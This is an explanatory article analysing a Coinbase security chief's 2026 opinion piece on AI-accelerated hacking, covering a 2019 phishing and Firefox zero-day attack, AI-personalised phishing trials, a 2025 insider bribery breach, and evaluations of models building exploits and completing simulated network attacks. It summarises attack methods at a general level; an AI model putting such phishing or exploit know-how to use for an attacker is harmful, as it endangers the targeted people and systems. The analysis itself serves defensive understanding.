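# The Coinbase security chief's warning that cheap AI is changing hacking

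## What Philip Martin wrote in May 2026

Philip Martin's *The AI arms race in cybersecurity has started. Most companies aren’t ready* is an opinion piece published in the American business magazine Fortune on 29 May 2026. Martin is the chief security officer of Coinbase, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges in the United States. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will shorten attacks on computer systems from weeks to hours, and that any well-funded group of attackers will soon be able to afford to run the models capable of this. He thinks companies should rebuild their defences to handle such fast attacks before they begin.

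Martin has led security at Coinbase since April 2016, according to *Philip Martin*, his entry in The Org's directory of company staff. Fortune's author page, *Philip Martin*, lists earlier senior security posts at the data-analysis company Palantir and at Amazon, and ten years as a US Army counterintelligence agent. At Palantir he built and led the incident response team, which steps in once an intruder has broken in, according to *Philip Martin*, his speaker biography for RSA Conference, a security industry event. His experience catching intruders shows in the piece, which is specific about what an attacker has to do and brief about how the AI models work.

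A cryptocurrency exchange is a company through which people buy, sell and store digital money such as bitcoin. A bank can often recall a fraudulent payment, but usually nobody can reverse one on a blockchain, the shared ledger that records who owns which coins. A thief who gets the coins out therefore tends to keep them. DL News' *‘AI-based super attacker’ threat looms as top crypto exchanges scramble for access* cites an estimate by the analysis firm Chainalysis that the industry lost $3.4 billion to hackers and other criminals in 2025. Deddy Lavid, who runs the crypto security firm Cyvers, told DL News that the industry's browsers, wallets and borrowed code are in many cases "directly connected to value transfer". A flaw that might only expose data at another business can therefore let a hacker steal money from a crypto business.

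The attackers are also unusually capable. *Coinbase's security team has fought crypto hackers for a decade* (Roberts, 2023) named North Korea and organised crime as the main ones. Martin called Coinbase "one of the larger targets out there today" in a November 2025 interview with the trade publication IT Brew (Nihill, *Coinbase CSO Philip Martin knows that security isn't forever*). He added that attack and defence work the same way at Coinbase as elsewhere, but the likelihood of an attack differs. His methods should therefore carry over to an ordinary manufacturer or hospital, though the urgency of his Fortune piece applies less to them.

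### The terms

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something it should not. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate jobs, and a person or model can be good at one but poor at the other.

A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Martin defines the term as "undiscovered software vulnerabilities", which is a little narrow, since a maker may know of a flaw for weeks before it has a fix. Zero-days are rare and expensive. An N-day is a publicly known vulnerability with a fix that many users have not yet installed. N-days are plentiful, and anyone can read about them. Phishing means tricking a person, by message or call, into giving access or opening something harmful, and the attacker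 often doesn't need a software flaw to do it.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools and reacting to results, whereas a plain chatbot just answers a question. An open-weight model is one whose files are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse a suspicious request or close a customer's account. It has no such control over copies of a model whose files it has released, and anyone with a copy can try to remove the safeguards.

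### The argument in six premises

Martin does not number his points, and he moves back and forth between them. Set in order, they come to this:

1. Frontier models have crossed a threshold in hacking skill. Martin writes that they can read a body of code as an experienced auditor does, with the speed and memory of a machine, and that this would have seemed speculative eighteen months earlier. His one example is a 27-year-old bug that a recent model found in OpenBSD, an operating system whose code people have checked unusually closely.

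2. AI will shrink weeks of an attacker's work to hours. He begins from a 2019 attack on Coinbase, in which the attackers spent weeks winning employees' trust, and he doubts that an "AI-driven adversary" would need even hours. He expects exploits to become faster, cheaper and more frequent.

3. Defenders hold the advantage today, because they know their own systems. Security is largely "a context problem", as he puts it. A company has its own code, its logs (the automatic records of what its machines did) and the history of how it built everything, and an outsider has to work most of that out. A strong model with this material in front of it can find weaknesses faster and more thoroughly. Coinbase already uses AI to check its applications, to harden its infrastructure and to launch simulated attacks on itself.

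4. The advantage fails where the code is public. His first case is decentralised finance, or DeFi: financial services run by public programs on a blockchain, whose code anyone can usually read. Attacker and auditor start there from the same text, and the better model wins. His second case is open-source software, the freely published code that most other software builds on. He warns of supply chain attacks, which means breaking into an organisation through software or services that it takes from others.

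5. The tools will get cheap and spread. He suggests that hardware costing $10 million today could cost closer to $100,000 in a year or two, and he is confident that open-weight equivalents of the best models will follow.

6. Companies should therefore use AI aggressively in their own defence, control the software they borrow, and rebuild their incident response around an attacker who works at machine speed. For borrowed software he recommends version pinning (staying on a chosen release until someone deliberately changes it) and a cool-down period, a fixed wait before developers may use a newly released version. He tells companies not to wait for vendors, and not to treat any single model release as the problem to solve.

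The piece offers little evidence, as one would expect at this length, beyond the 2019 attack, the OpenBSD bug and the hardware forecast. People carried out the 2019 attack without the kind of AI Martin is writing about, and turning a bug that a model finds into a break-in takes further work. Martin does not describe an actual attack in which criminals used AI to do in hours what used to take them weeks. He infers what attackers will do with the models from what the models can do. That inference may well be sound, but the evidence for it has to come from other people.

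Martin describes two separate advantages for defenders, knowledge of their own systems and early access to the strongest models, but treats them almost as one. Cheap open-weight models would end the early access, which he calls temporary, but would not, at least directly, give an outsider access to a company's logs or private code. So even if his cost forecast comes true in full, his reasoning implies that a company with private code and good records would keep part of its advantage, while a DeFi project would keep very little. He does not draw this conclusion, and instead ends on staying "ahead long enough to matter", which is more pessimistic than his premises require.

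Martin also puts a condition on this advantage, writing that defenders "should win" where they can deploy the tools first and at scale. A firm with three overworked administrators knows its own network well, but it gets little benefit from that knowledge because nobody has time to give it to a model.

Some of Martin's recommendations depend more than others on his forecast about AI. Pinning versions and waiting before installing new releases would be sensible even without AI. Martin told Nihill in the 2025 interview that supply-chain attacks were already at the top of his mind, because many libraries have only a few maintainers and loose rules about who may contribute. Rebuilding incident response is slow and expensive, and the case for doing it immediately depends heavily on whether attacks speed up as much as he expects.

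### The headline and the body

The claim that "Most companies aren't ready" appears only in the headline, and Martin never supports it in the article. He cites no survey of companies, gives no count of the unprepared and doesn't define readiness. His advice implies that somebody needs it, but he goes no further. Magazine editors usually write the headlines, so the words may not be his. In a one-line summary on its *Crypto* page, Fortune says only that Coinbase's head of security "offers tips".

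Summaries also tend to lose the distinction Martin makes between the present and the future. Of the present, he writes in a one-sentence paragraph, "Today, that shift favors the defender." He says AI is already changing how attacks occur, but almost all of his frightening claims are predictions. Supply chain attacks "will become much more common", attackers will work at machine speed "soon enough", and open-weight equivalents "will follow". Four months earlier, the same magazine had gone further with a headline that described hacking as already cheap, *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business* (Goldman, 2026). A fair test of Martin's argument against events would use his own version, in which defenders are ahead in May 2026 and the trouble comes when the tools spread.

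The fall from $10 million to $100,000 that Martin describes is in the cost of the hardware that runs a frontier model, not the cost of an attack. An attack could cost far less for someone who rents a model by the hour or steals access to one, though its cost also includes human labour. Even at the lower figure, he refers to "any well-resourced attacker group", so he is thinking of organised gangs and states, not amateurs.

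Martin writes that the hardest part of his job is planning for "threat models that don’t fully exist yet". A threat model is a working description of who might attack and how. He worries most that everyone, himself included, is picturing an AI attack as a faster version of an ordinary attack, when the real changes may take some other form. That fear is reasonable but hard to test, because no finding about the speed of familiar attacks could confirm it or rule it out.

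### Claude Mythos Preview and Coinbase's interest

The piece came out during an argument about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the AI company Anthropic announced in early April 2026 but declined to release to the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* describes a programme that instead gave access to organisations that would use the model to secure important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also received access. Coinbase was not among the named partners. On 14 April Yueqi Yang, crypto correspondent at the technology news site The Information, reported that crypto firms, including Coinbase and its larger rival Binance, were seeking access too. Martin confirmed the talks, and ForkLog's *Binance and Coinbase Seek Access to Anthropic’s ‘Dangerous’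 AI Model* quotes him as saying that Mythos and its successors would "accelerate both digital threats and digital defenses".

Six weeks later, in Fortune, he praised Anthropic and its peers for releasing such capabilities carefully and giving defenders a head start. "That's the right approach", he wrote. He did not mention that his own company had been negotiating for early access. He also did not mention that Coinbase was already an Anthropic customer, using Claude in customer support, as Blockport's *Coinbase in talks with Anthropic for Claude Mythos access* notes. Martin has a personal stake in the wider field too, since investors in security firms benefit when businesses spend more on security. The Org lists him as an adviser to Lytical Ventures, a venture capital firm, and as an investor and adviser at Silicon Valley CISO Investments, a group of security chiefs who back young companies.

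None of this makes him wrong, and some of it counts in his favour. The talks were public knowledge by the time he wrote. He recommends no product, and his advice "Don’t wait on vendors" would be odd if he were trying to win them business. Several of his suggestions require little more than patience. Coinbase also bears the losses from its own mistakes, which gives its security chief a strong reason to judge threats correctly. Only his approval of restricted release should be discounted. He hoped to be among those given access, so his approval isn't independent support for Anthropic's policy.

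The same caution applies to the closest support for Martin's forecast, because it comes from Anthropic, the firm that sells Mythos. On 2 June, four days after Martin's piece, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further partners and predicted that many other AI companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, which is close to Martin's timetable. A week later, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale with safeguards against hacking, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

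Martin opens with a 2019 attack that Coinbase stopped with no loss of customer funds. He leaves out a less flattering case from 2025, reported by Blockport, in which insiders exposed the data of about 70,000 users and Coinbase refused to pay a $20 million ransom. That case would have fitted his argument badly, since a company whose own people leak its data gains little from faster software.

Coinbase reassured its customers in a blog post of 28 November 2026 that there was no credible evidence of advances in AI directly threatening their crypto, according to the Chinese financial news service 智通财经 in *AI“攻破”加密货币安全？* (2026), whose title asks whether AI has "broken" crypto security. The post is consistent with Martin's warning in May, which was about the ordinary software and staff around the coins. It concerned, among other things, the digital signatures that prove a transfer comes from the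 coins' owner, and Martin had never suggested that AI would break those. Lavid had made the same distinction in the spring, when he told DL News that AI was unlikely to break Bitcoin itself and that the losses would come "at the edges".

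## What weeks of preparation meant in the 2019 attack on Coinbase

Whether Martin is right that an AI-driven attacker "wouldn't need weeks" depends on how the 2019 attackers used their weeks of preparation. Coinbase's detailed account of the attack, published on 8 August 2019, shows how they spent most of that time.

### The attack by date

On 28 May 2019 the attackers registered the web domain from which they would later deliver their exploit. By then they had broken into, or created, two email accounts at the University of Cambridge, according to The Register's *Anatomy of an attack*. On 30 May about a dozen Coinbase employees received an email from a "Gregory Harris", who claimed to administer research grants at Cambridge. He mentioned their past work and asked for help judging projects competing for an award, according to CoinDesk's *Coinbase Sets Out How It Foiled a 'Sophisticated' Hacking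 Attack*. The email came from a genuine Cambridge address and contained nothing harmful, so it passed the spam filters. Several employees wrote back. More emails arrived over the next two weeks or so, and "nothing seemed amiss", according to Coinbase's account, quoted in Naked Security's *Coinbase explains background to June zero-day Firefox attack*.

Harris sent a link at 6:31 a.m. Pacific time on Monday 17 June. The linked page checked the visitor's operating system and browser. Mac users who weren't using Firefox saw a convincing error message that told them to install it. Firefox users got the exploit, which chained two zero-days. The first let code on a web page take control of the browser. The second let that code escape the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer. An attacker needed both to take over the whole computer. The next step would have been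 to install a backdoor, a hidden program for controlling the computer from outside.

According to Naked Security, the attackers initially targeted 200 people and selected five of them for the exploit. The 200 probably include people at other firms, since only a dozen Coinbase employees received the first email. Tenable's *CVE-2019-11707, CVE-2019-11708* also reports that Martin said at the time that Coinbase was not the only "crypto org" under attack.

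Coinbase stopped the attack within hours. One recipient became suspicious and reported it, and automated alerts also fired. The security team found one affected computer, revoked every credential on it and locked the employee's accounts. It then gave the exploit code to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which fixed the first flaw the next day and the second within the week.

Samuel Groß of Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had reported one of the two flaws to Mozilla on 15 April, according to Tenable's *Mozilla Patches Type Confusion Zero-Day in Firefox*. Mozilla fixed it nine weeks later. Coinbase thought it unlikely that the attackers had learned of the flaw through Groß. They were relying on an exploit that Mozilla could have disabled at any time during those nine weeks.

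### The work an AI model could take over

The attackers in 2019 had to find about 200 people worth approaching and learn enough about them to write a plausible message. AI can now do much of that research for a few cents a person. The best evidence is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), a field trial with 7,741 participants at a university. For the personalised AI emails, the system started with only an email address. It searched the web for that address, used one language model to extract what the pages revealed about the person, and used another to write a suitable email. The paper reports a cost of about $0.03 an email, but it also gives a budget of $150 for writing to all 3,310 people with public information, which is about $0.045 each.

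Cheap automated research on targets isn't always accurate. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), published in a journal this June, reports a 2024 trial in which an automated tool's profiles of people were accurate in 88% of cases. At that rate, a list of 200 people would include about 24 with a faulty profile. A criminal who sends bulk mail can ignore those errors, but an attacker with two zero-days to protect has more reason to worry, because a stranger who gets an employee's career wrong is likely to arouse suspicion.

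Narrowing 200 people to five is harder to automate reliably. The attackers presumably chose people partly by whether and how they replied, and neither trial tested that kind of selection. Czybik and colleagues found that people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked most often, so gathering more information about a target doesn't necessarily produce more clicks.

**Building trust.** Trials of AI-written phishing measure something close to this, though not quite the same thing. In the university trial 3.9% of recipients clicked on a generic phishing email, 10.0% clicked on one that AI had personalised, and 24.2% clicked on one that a person had researched and written. AI therefore made phishing much more effective at almost no cost, but a human who took the trouble still did more than twice as well. (The paper puts the gain from AI personalisation at 2.74 times, while BIFOLD's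 *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from the Berlin institute where several of the researchers work, has 2.4.)

Heiding and colleagues had found no such gap between AI and people. In their trial, 54% clicked on emails by human experts, 54% on fully automated ones and 56% on AI emails that a human had helped with, against 12% for ordinary scam emails. But the trial split 101 participants into four groups of about 25, which gives a margin of error of nearly 20 percentage points either way, so the tie is weak evidence that AI had caught up with experts. The larger trial deserves more weight, though it probably understates what AI can do now. As BIFOLD points out, its researchers used only simple models that they ran themselves, and the participants had received security training and knew they were in a study.

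Click rates also vary widely between organisations. Czybik and colleagues cite an earlier trial by Weinz and colleagues, with 36,699 participants in organisations of various sizes. Generic AI-written phishing in that trial drew clicks from more than 30% of recipients in some cases, particularly at smaller companies. The 10% figure is therefore not a forecast for the staff of a crypto exchange.

A bigger difficulty is that the 2019 attackers didn't ask anyone to click until the eighteenth day. Neither trial tested a long exchange of emails, and it is hard to see how researchers could test one without deceiving people for weeks. Even one-off messages raise ethical problems. For *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), researchers asked participants to judge AI emails built from public social media posts instead of trying to trick the people the emails were about. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026),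 researchers showed people AI-written emails with increasing amounts of workplace information and asked what they would do. The researchers caution that the answers may not match how people treat real email.

The same team concludes from earlier research that a message's credibility depends on the information in it, the apparent sender, the relationship between sender and recipient, and whether the request fits workplace norms. A language model can supply the information and a suitable tone, but much of Harris's credibility came from a real Cambridge address, which good writing cannot provide.

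AI clearly removes the work of corresponding with targets. In 2019 a person probably had to read each reply, remember what Harris had already said and write the next email. One attacker with a model could keep up thousands of such exchanges, though their quality would probably be somewhat lower.

Obtaining the two zero-days was probably the most skilled part of the job, and it is the part the public knows least about. One of the flaws became usable only after a Firefox update on 12 May, so the attackers took at most 36 days to find it and build a working exploit. If they had the exploit ready when they registered the domain, they took no more than 16 days. They did this without today's AI. A model that can find old bugs in OpenBSD could plausibly shorten the search, which would also affect how long it makes sense for attackers to wait before they strike.

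**Setting up infrastructure.** There was less time to save here. Anyone can register a domain in minutes, and the attackers did so two days before they began emailing their targets. They also copied parts of the university's website, which a model that writes code could do quickly. Getting the two Cambridge accounts may have taken much longer, and the phishing trials don't show how much AI would help with that. Czybik and colleagues assumed an attacker who already had a believable domain or a stolen account, so their figure of three cents an email excludes the work of getting either.

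### The eighteen days of waiting

The rest of the preparation was waiting, which took up most of the time. Eighteen days passed between the first email and the link, and the attackers may have spent only a few hours of that time writing to Coinbase.

Some of the delay came from the employees, because busy people can take a while to get round to a favour for a stranger, such as judging entries for an award. A model that answers in ten seconds cannot make an engineer reply any sooner. Attackers might even have to delay the model's replies, since an instant answer from a university administrator at three in the morning would look odd.

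The attackers also chose to wait. As long as Harris sent only harmless emails, automatic defences had no malicious link or file to detect, and each friendly exchange made the eventual link look more normal. Waiting was risky, because Mozilla could have fixed either flaw in the meantime. The attackers may not have known that Groß had reported one of them, but anyone who holds a zero-day knows that it can stop working without notice. They evidently thought gaining trust was worth the risk, unless the exploit wasn't ready until the middle of June. In that case, they spent some of those weeks finishing the exploit, and AI could have shortened that work.

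If an AI attacker skipped the waiting and put the link in the first email, 200 personalised emails would cost about $6 and bring 20 clicks at the university trial's rates. That is four times as many people as the 2019 attackers selected for the exploit. But the 180 other recipients could also report the link, so the attacker would be more likely to lose the exploit. In 2019, one suspicious employee and some automatic alerts were enough to expose the attack, and a day later Mozilla had fixed the first flaw for everyone.

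How much that loss matters depends on what the exploit cost. Attackers with a single pair of rare zero-days have good reason to spend weeks choosing five people. If a model could supply a new pair cheaply, they could risk losing one in a hasty campaign and would have much less reason to be patient. The weeks of preparation would then disappear even if AI didn't make people trust strangers faster. This is the strongest argument for Martin's claim, and it depends much more on the supply of zero-days than on phishing.

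Without cheap zero-days, an AI attacker who wanted the same trust and secrecy would probably still need about eighteen days. But the attacker could approach a thousand companies in that time, with little more human effort than it once took to approach a few. Martin expects attacks to become "faster, cheaper and more frequent". The phishing trials directly support "cheaper" and make "more frequent" likely. They support "faster" much less, at least for an attack that depends on a victim's trust. His "hours" is a reasonable guess for the human work that would remain, but doubtful for the time from first contact to break-in.

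### The bribery case of 2025

Coinbase (2025) disclosed a data theft in a regulatory filing on 15 May 2025. It said that criminals appeared to have paid several contractors or employees in support roles outside the United States to copy customer information. These people already had access to the systems for their jobs, so the theft involved no browser exploit. They took names, addresses, phone numbers, images of identity documents, account balances and transaction histories. They did not get passwords or private keys, the secret codes that control the coins, and they had no access to customers' funds.

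On 11 May 2025, criminals emailed Coinbase demanding $20 million to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and publicly offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest and conviction (Coinbase, 2025). Coinbase's lawyers told the US state of Maine that 69,461 people were affected, in a notice published under *Data Breach Notifications* (2025). They attributed the breach to "insider wrongdoing" and dated it to 26 December 2024, 136 days before the email.

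In the meantime, Coinbase's monitoring had caught individual support workers looking at data without a business reason, and the company had dismissed them. TaskUs, an outsourcing company that supplied support staff, told Fortune (2025) that it had identified two such people early that year. It believed that a "much broader, coordinated criminal campaign" had recruited them and had also affected other Coinbase service providers. Coinbase concluded that the separate cases were connected only after it received the email. An anonymous source told Bloomberg that the hackers had had "near-constant access" to valuable customer data since January, according to Molly White's newsletter on the crypto industry.

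Coinbase first estimated that the theft would cost it between $180 million and $400 million. It recorded $307 million of expenses for the theft in a single quarter, according to its *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). It paid out $311.2 million in cash during 2025, according to its annual report, as reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026). These two figures overlap, so adding them would count some costs twice. The cash covered voluntary repayments to customers and direct legal costs. Litigation was continuing as of February 2026. Paying the ransom might not have saved much of this money, since some customers had already sent funds to the criminals.

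The elaborate 2019 attack compromised one computer and took no customer funds, while the attack that needed only bribes cost Coinbase more than $300 million. Two cases are too few to establish which method is more dangerous in general, and the 2019 attack might have cost far more had it succeeded. But the bribery case shows that an attacker can do enormous damage without being fast or technically advanced.

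Cheap AI would probably have changed little about the theft itself. The criminals needed people with legitimate access who would take a bribe. Fortune reported that support workers in these jobs earned low wages by American standards, which made some of them easier to bribe, and bribing them required no improvement in AI models. A model could have helped to find support workers and send them offers, but the criminals recruited across several providers anyway, and somebody still had to pay the insiders. Insiders, unlike a model, can also be arrested. In December 2025 Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, announced the arrest of a former customer service agent in India, according to Bloomberg's *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack* (2025). The criminals also had little need for speed, since the insiders' access lasted for months.

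AI could have made a larger difference after the theft. The criminals used the stolen records to trick customers into handing over money, which is the kind of work the phishing trials measured. At three cents each, personalised messages to all 69,461 people would cost about $2,100. The stolen records would also have spared the criminals most of the research, and they showed how much money each customer had, which a web search would rarely reveal.

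## How well AI models find and exploit software flaws

Whether attackers can do without weeks of preparation depends largely on whether AI is skilled enough to supply them with exploits. Martin claims that models have crossed a threshold in hacking skill, and testers have published much more evidence on that claim since he wrote in May 2026.

"Hacking skill" covers three abilities that people often confuse: finding vulnerabilities, building exploits, and carrying an attack through a network. The third involves moving from one computer to the next, collecting passwords and access, until the attacker can reach something valuable. *CyScenarioBench* presents a test from Irregular, a company that assesses the security risks of AI models. It reports that models often do well on single tasks but then fail when they have to put the tasks in sequence or recover from their own errors.

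### The OpenBSD bug

Martin's only example is of AI finding a flaw, a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's technical account of the model, explains how the bug worked.

Computers on the internet send each other data in numbered pieces, and the receiver reports which pieces have arrived. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps. The code that updates this list had two small mistakes. It checked where a reported range ended but not where it began, which was usually harmless. It could also delete the only entry on the list and then try to attach a new entry to it. That should never happen, because it requires a number to be both low and high. But because the code didn't check the start of the range, an outsider could send a number so far out of range that the computer's arithmetic went wrong, both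 conditions appeared true, and the machine crashed.

An attacker could have used this bug to crash OpenBSD machines remotely and repeatedly, which is a serious problem because OpenBSD often runs firewalls and routers. But Carlini and colleagues don't describe a way to use it to take over a machine, read its files or run a program on it. The bug could have caused an outage at a company like Coinbase, but a thief would have needed another way to reach the coins.

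The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection and asked the model to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, looked for possible mistakes and ran the program to test for them. It then either wrote a bug report or reported that it had found nothing. The researchers ran many copies at once and gave each a different file so they wouldn't all find the same bug. They started with the files the model had rated most likely to contain one. A final copy checked each report and discarded the trivial ones. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD produced this bug and several dozen lesser findings, at a total cost of under $20,000.

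This is like having a thousand fairly good auditors who each read one file and mostly find little, which is a little different from Martin's picture of an experienced auditor with a machine's memory. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The bug's age is also less impressive than it sounds, because a bug can survive for 27 years if everyone assumes somebody else has checked the file. Carlini and colleagues make much the same point about another old flaw. They think the main change is that a model can search essentially every important file, including those a person would skip.

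The same method found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing library that developers test very heavily, though the researchers thought the flaw would be hard to exploit. They also reported thousands of other flaws that the model rated as high or critical. Human experts reviewed 198 of these reports and gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases, and a rating within one level of it in 98%. That is good evidence that most of the findings were real and serious. Outsiders could not check the rest in April because software makers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was withholding the details of the others.

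### From a flaw to a working exploit

Modern systems contain many protections against flaws that nobody has found yet. One common protection randomizes where code and data sit in memory, so an attacker who can overwrite memory doesn't know what he is overwriting. Attackers often have to chain several vulnerabilities to get past such defences, and until this year AI models were bad at doing this.

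Anthropic's clearest comparison used flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since fixed them. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. The rise from 2 to 181 is too large to be luck, although the precise success rate can't be calculated because Carlini and colleagues don't give the exact number of attempts.

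An important limit on the comparison, given in a footnote, is that the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the browser's sandbox. Mythos Preview's 181 exploits therefore did only half of what the 2019 attackers' exploit did, since that one also escaped the sandbox.

Anthropic also reported complete browser attacks. In one case, the model chained four vulnerabilities and escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, researchers worked with it to build a web page that could write to the core of a visitor's operating system. Coinbase faced a very similar kind of attack in 2019. These claims were the hardest in Anthropic's account to check because the flaws were still unpatched and the researchers gave no technical details.

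The best-documented exploit attacked FreeBSD, another operating system. Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw and built an exploit that let a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. The model worked for several hours without human help after the first request. FreeBSD was an easier target than most because several standard protections did not cover that piece of code. An outside firm had also got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw, but only with a person guiding it.

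Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers, held up better. Mythos Preview found many flaws in its core that an attacker could trigger remotely, but Linux's layered defences kept the model from exploiting any of them remotely, even after several thousand scans. The model did build nearly a dozen exploits that let an ordinary user of a Linux machine take full control of it by chaining two to four vulnerabilities. To use one of these, an attacker would already need access to the machine, perhaps gained by tricking an employee.

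The researchers also tested the model on N-days, which are flaws that are already publicly known. They gave it a list of 100 Linux flaws from 2024 and 2025, and it chose 40 that looked exploitable. It then built working exploits for more than half of them. In a few cases the model referred to published exploitation guides, so some of the credit may belong to other people.

Martin expects AI to shrink weeks of work to hours, and Carlini and colleagues report almost exactly that for exploits. They write that Mythos Preview took hours to build some exploits that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. They also write that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked for exploits overnight and had working ones by morning. These are anecdotes from the company that makes the model, and the testers' figure of weeks is an estimate. They were still the most direct support for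 Martin's forecast when he made it, though he didn't cite them. They cover only building the exploit, which was one part of the work in 2019.

A broader test better shows how often the model succeeds. Anthropic regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects, from roughly 7,000 starting points, and grades the worst failure they cause from 1 (a simple crash) to 5 (full control of the program). Opus 4.6 reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully updated targets. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker may need only one success, and Anthropic ran each model only once from each starting point.

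### How large the jump was

Nearly all of these results come from Anthropic, which had an obvious stake in them. The most useful outside check is *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It reaches quite different conclusions about exploiting flaws than about finding them.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests of exploit ability into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some of the tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Epoch AI says this mix-up partly explains why some sceptics argued that the two models were equally good and the alarm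 over Mythos must be exaggerated.

Being seven months ahead of the trend also means that ordinary progress would have brought models to the same level by about November 2026, with the interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. Martin's argument depends on models with this skill existing, whether or not Mythos Preview is exceptional. If Anthropic oversold Mythos Preview, such models would arrive only a year or so later.

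Epoch AI could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was also giving its partners up to $100 million in free use of its models, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tools. Earlier models might have found many of these flaws too. AISLE, a security startup, says even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among thousands of files, so AISLE's claim weakens Anthropic's case but doesn't refute it.

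Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, a free data-transfer program used by a vast number of devices. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity, and Epoch AI counts the other four as false alarms. The lead maintainer wrote that he saw "no evidence" that the model found problems at a more advanced level than earlier tools had.

He based his judgment on one scan of curl, an unusually well-maintained project. Its maintainers had already run several other AI scanners on it and fixed what those found, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI reasonably concludes that AI was already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. It thinks the model's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter, both of which save people time. XBOW, a security firm that tested the model with ten experts, was more impressed.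 It called the model "a major advance" but also saw limits, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

Martin's example is therefore about finding flaws, the ability in which the new model's advance is least certain. The exploit results would have supported his warning better. If models could already find flaws well before April, they had partly crossed the threshold he describes before he wrote, and the change that spring was in how many of those flaws a model could turn into usable exploits.

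In a more recent test, the consulting firm Booz Allen gave nine frontier models a flaw it had planted, and all of them scored near the maximum. On a real flaw they had not seen before, in a large software library, all nine scored zero, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One flaw in one library proves little, given that Anthropic needed a thousand runs to find its best bug in OpenBSD, but the result is a good reason to distrust high scores on planted flaws.

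Irregular's FrontierCyber test gives a model a security goal to reach on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium ones, compared with 14% and 15% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Success on real software is evidently no longer rare, though GPT-6 Astra still failed most of the medium tasks. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi reports that it also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which covers 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. Doubts about whether AI models could build exploits were reasonable at the start of 2026 but are now out of date.

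### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has done the most visible work on whole attacks. It also gives models individual puzzles in which they must break into a system and retrieve hidden text. On expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Because a puzzle tests only one skill at a time, AISI also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of many computers.

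The Last Ones range imitates a company's network. The model has to steal data from a protected internal database, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the route as 32 steps in nine stages, including exploring the network, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts about 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

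AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview, tested a month later, finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier version. With so few attempts, that difference could easily be chance. A second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, gives firmer evidence of improvement. No model had finished it before, and the newer version did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

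The results also depend on how much computing the tester pays for. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the institute's paper on the two ranges, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing added roughly the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no levelling off. A failed attempt may therefore show only that the tester stopped too early, and an attacker with a larger budget could get further with the same model.

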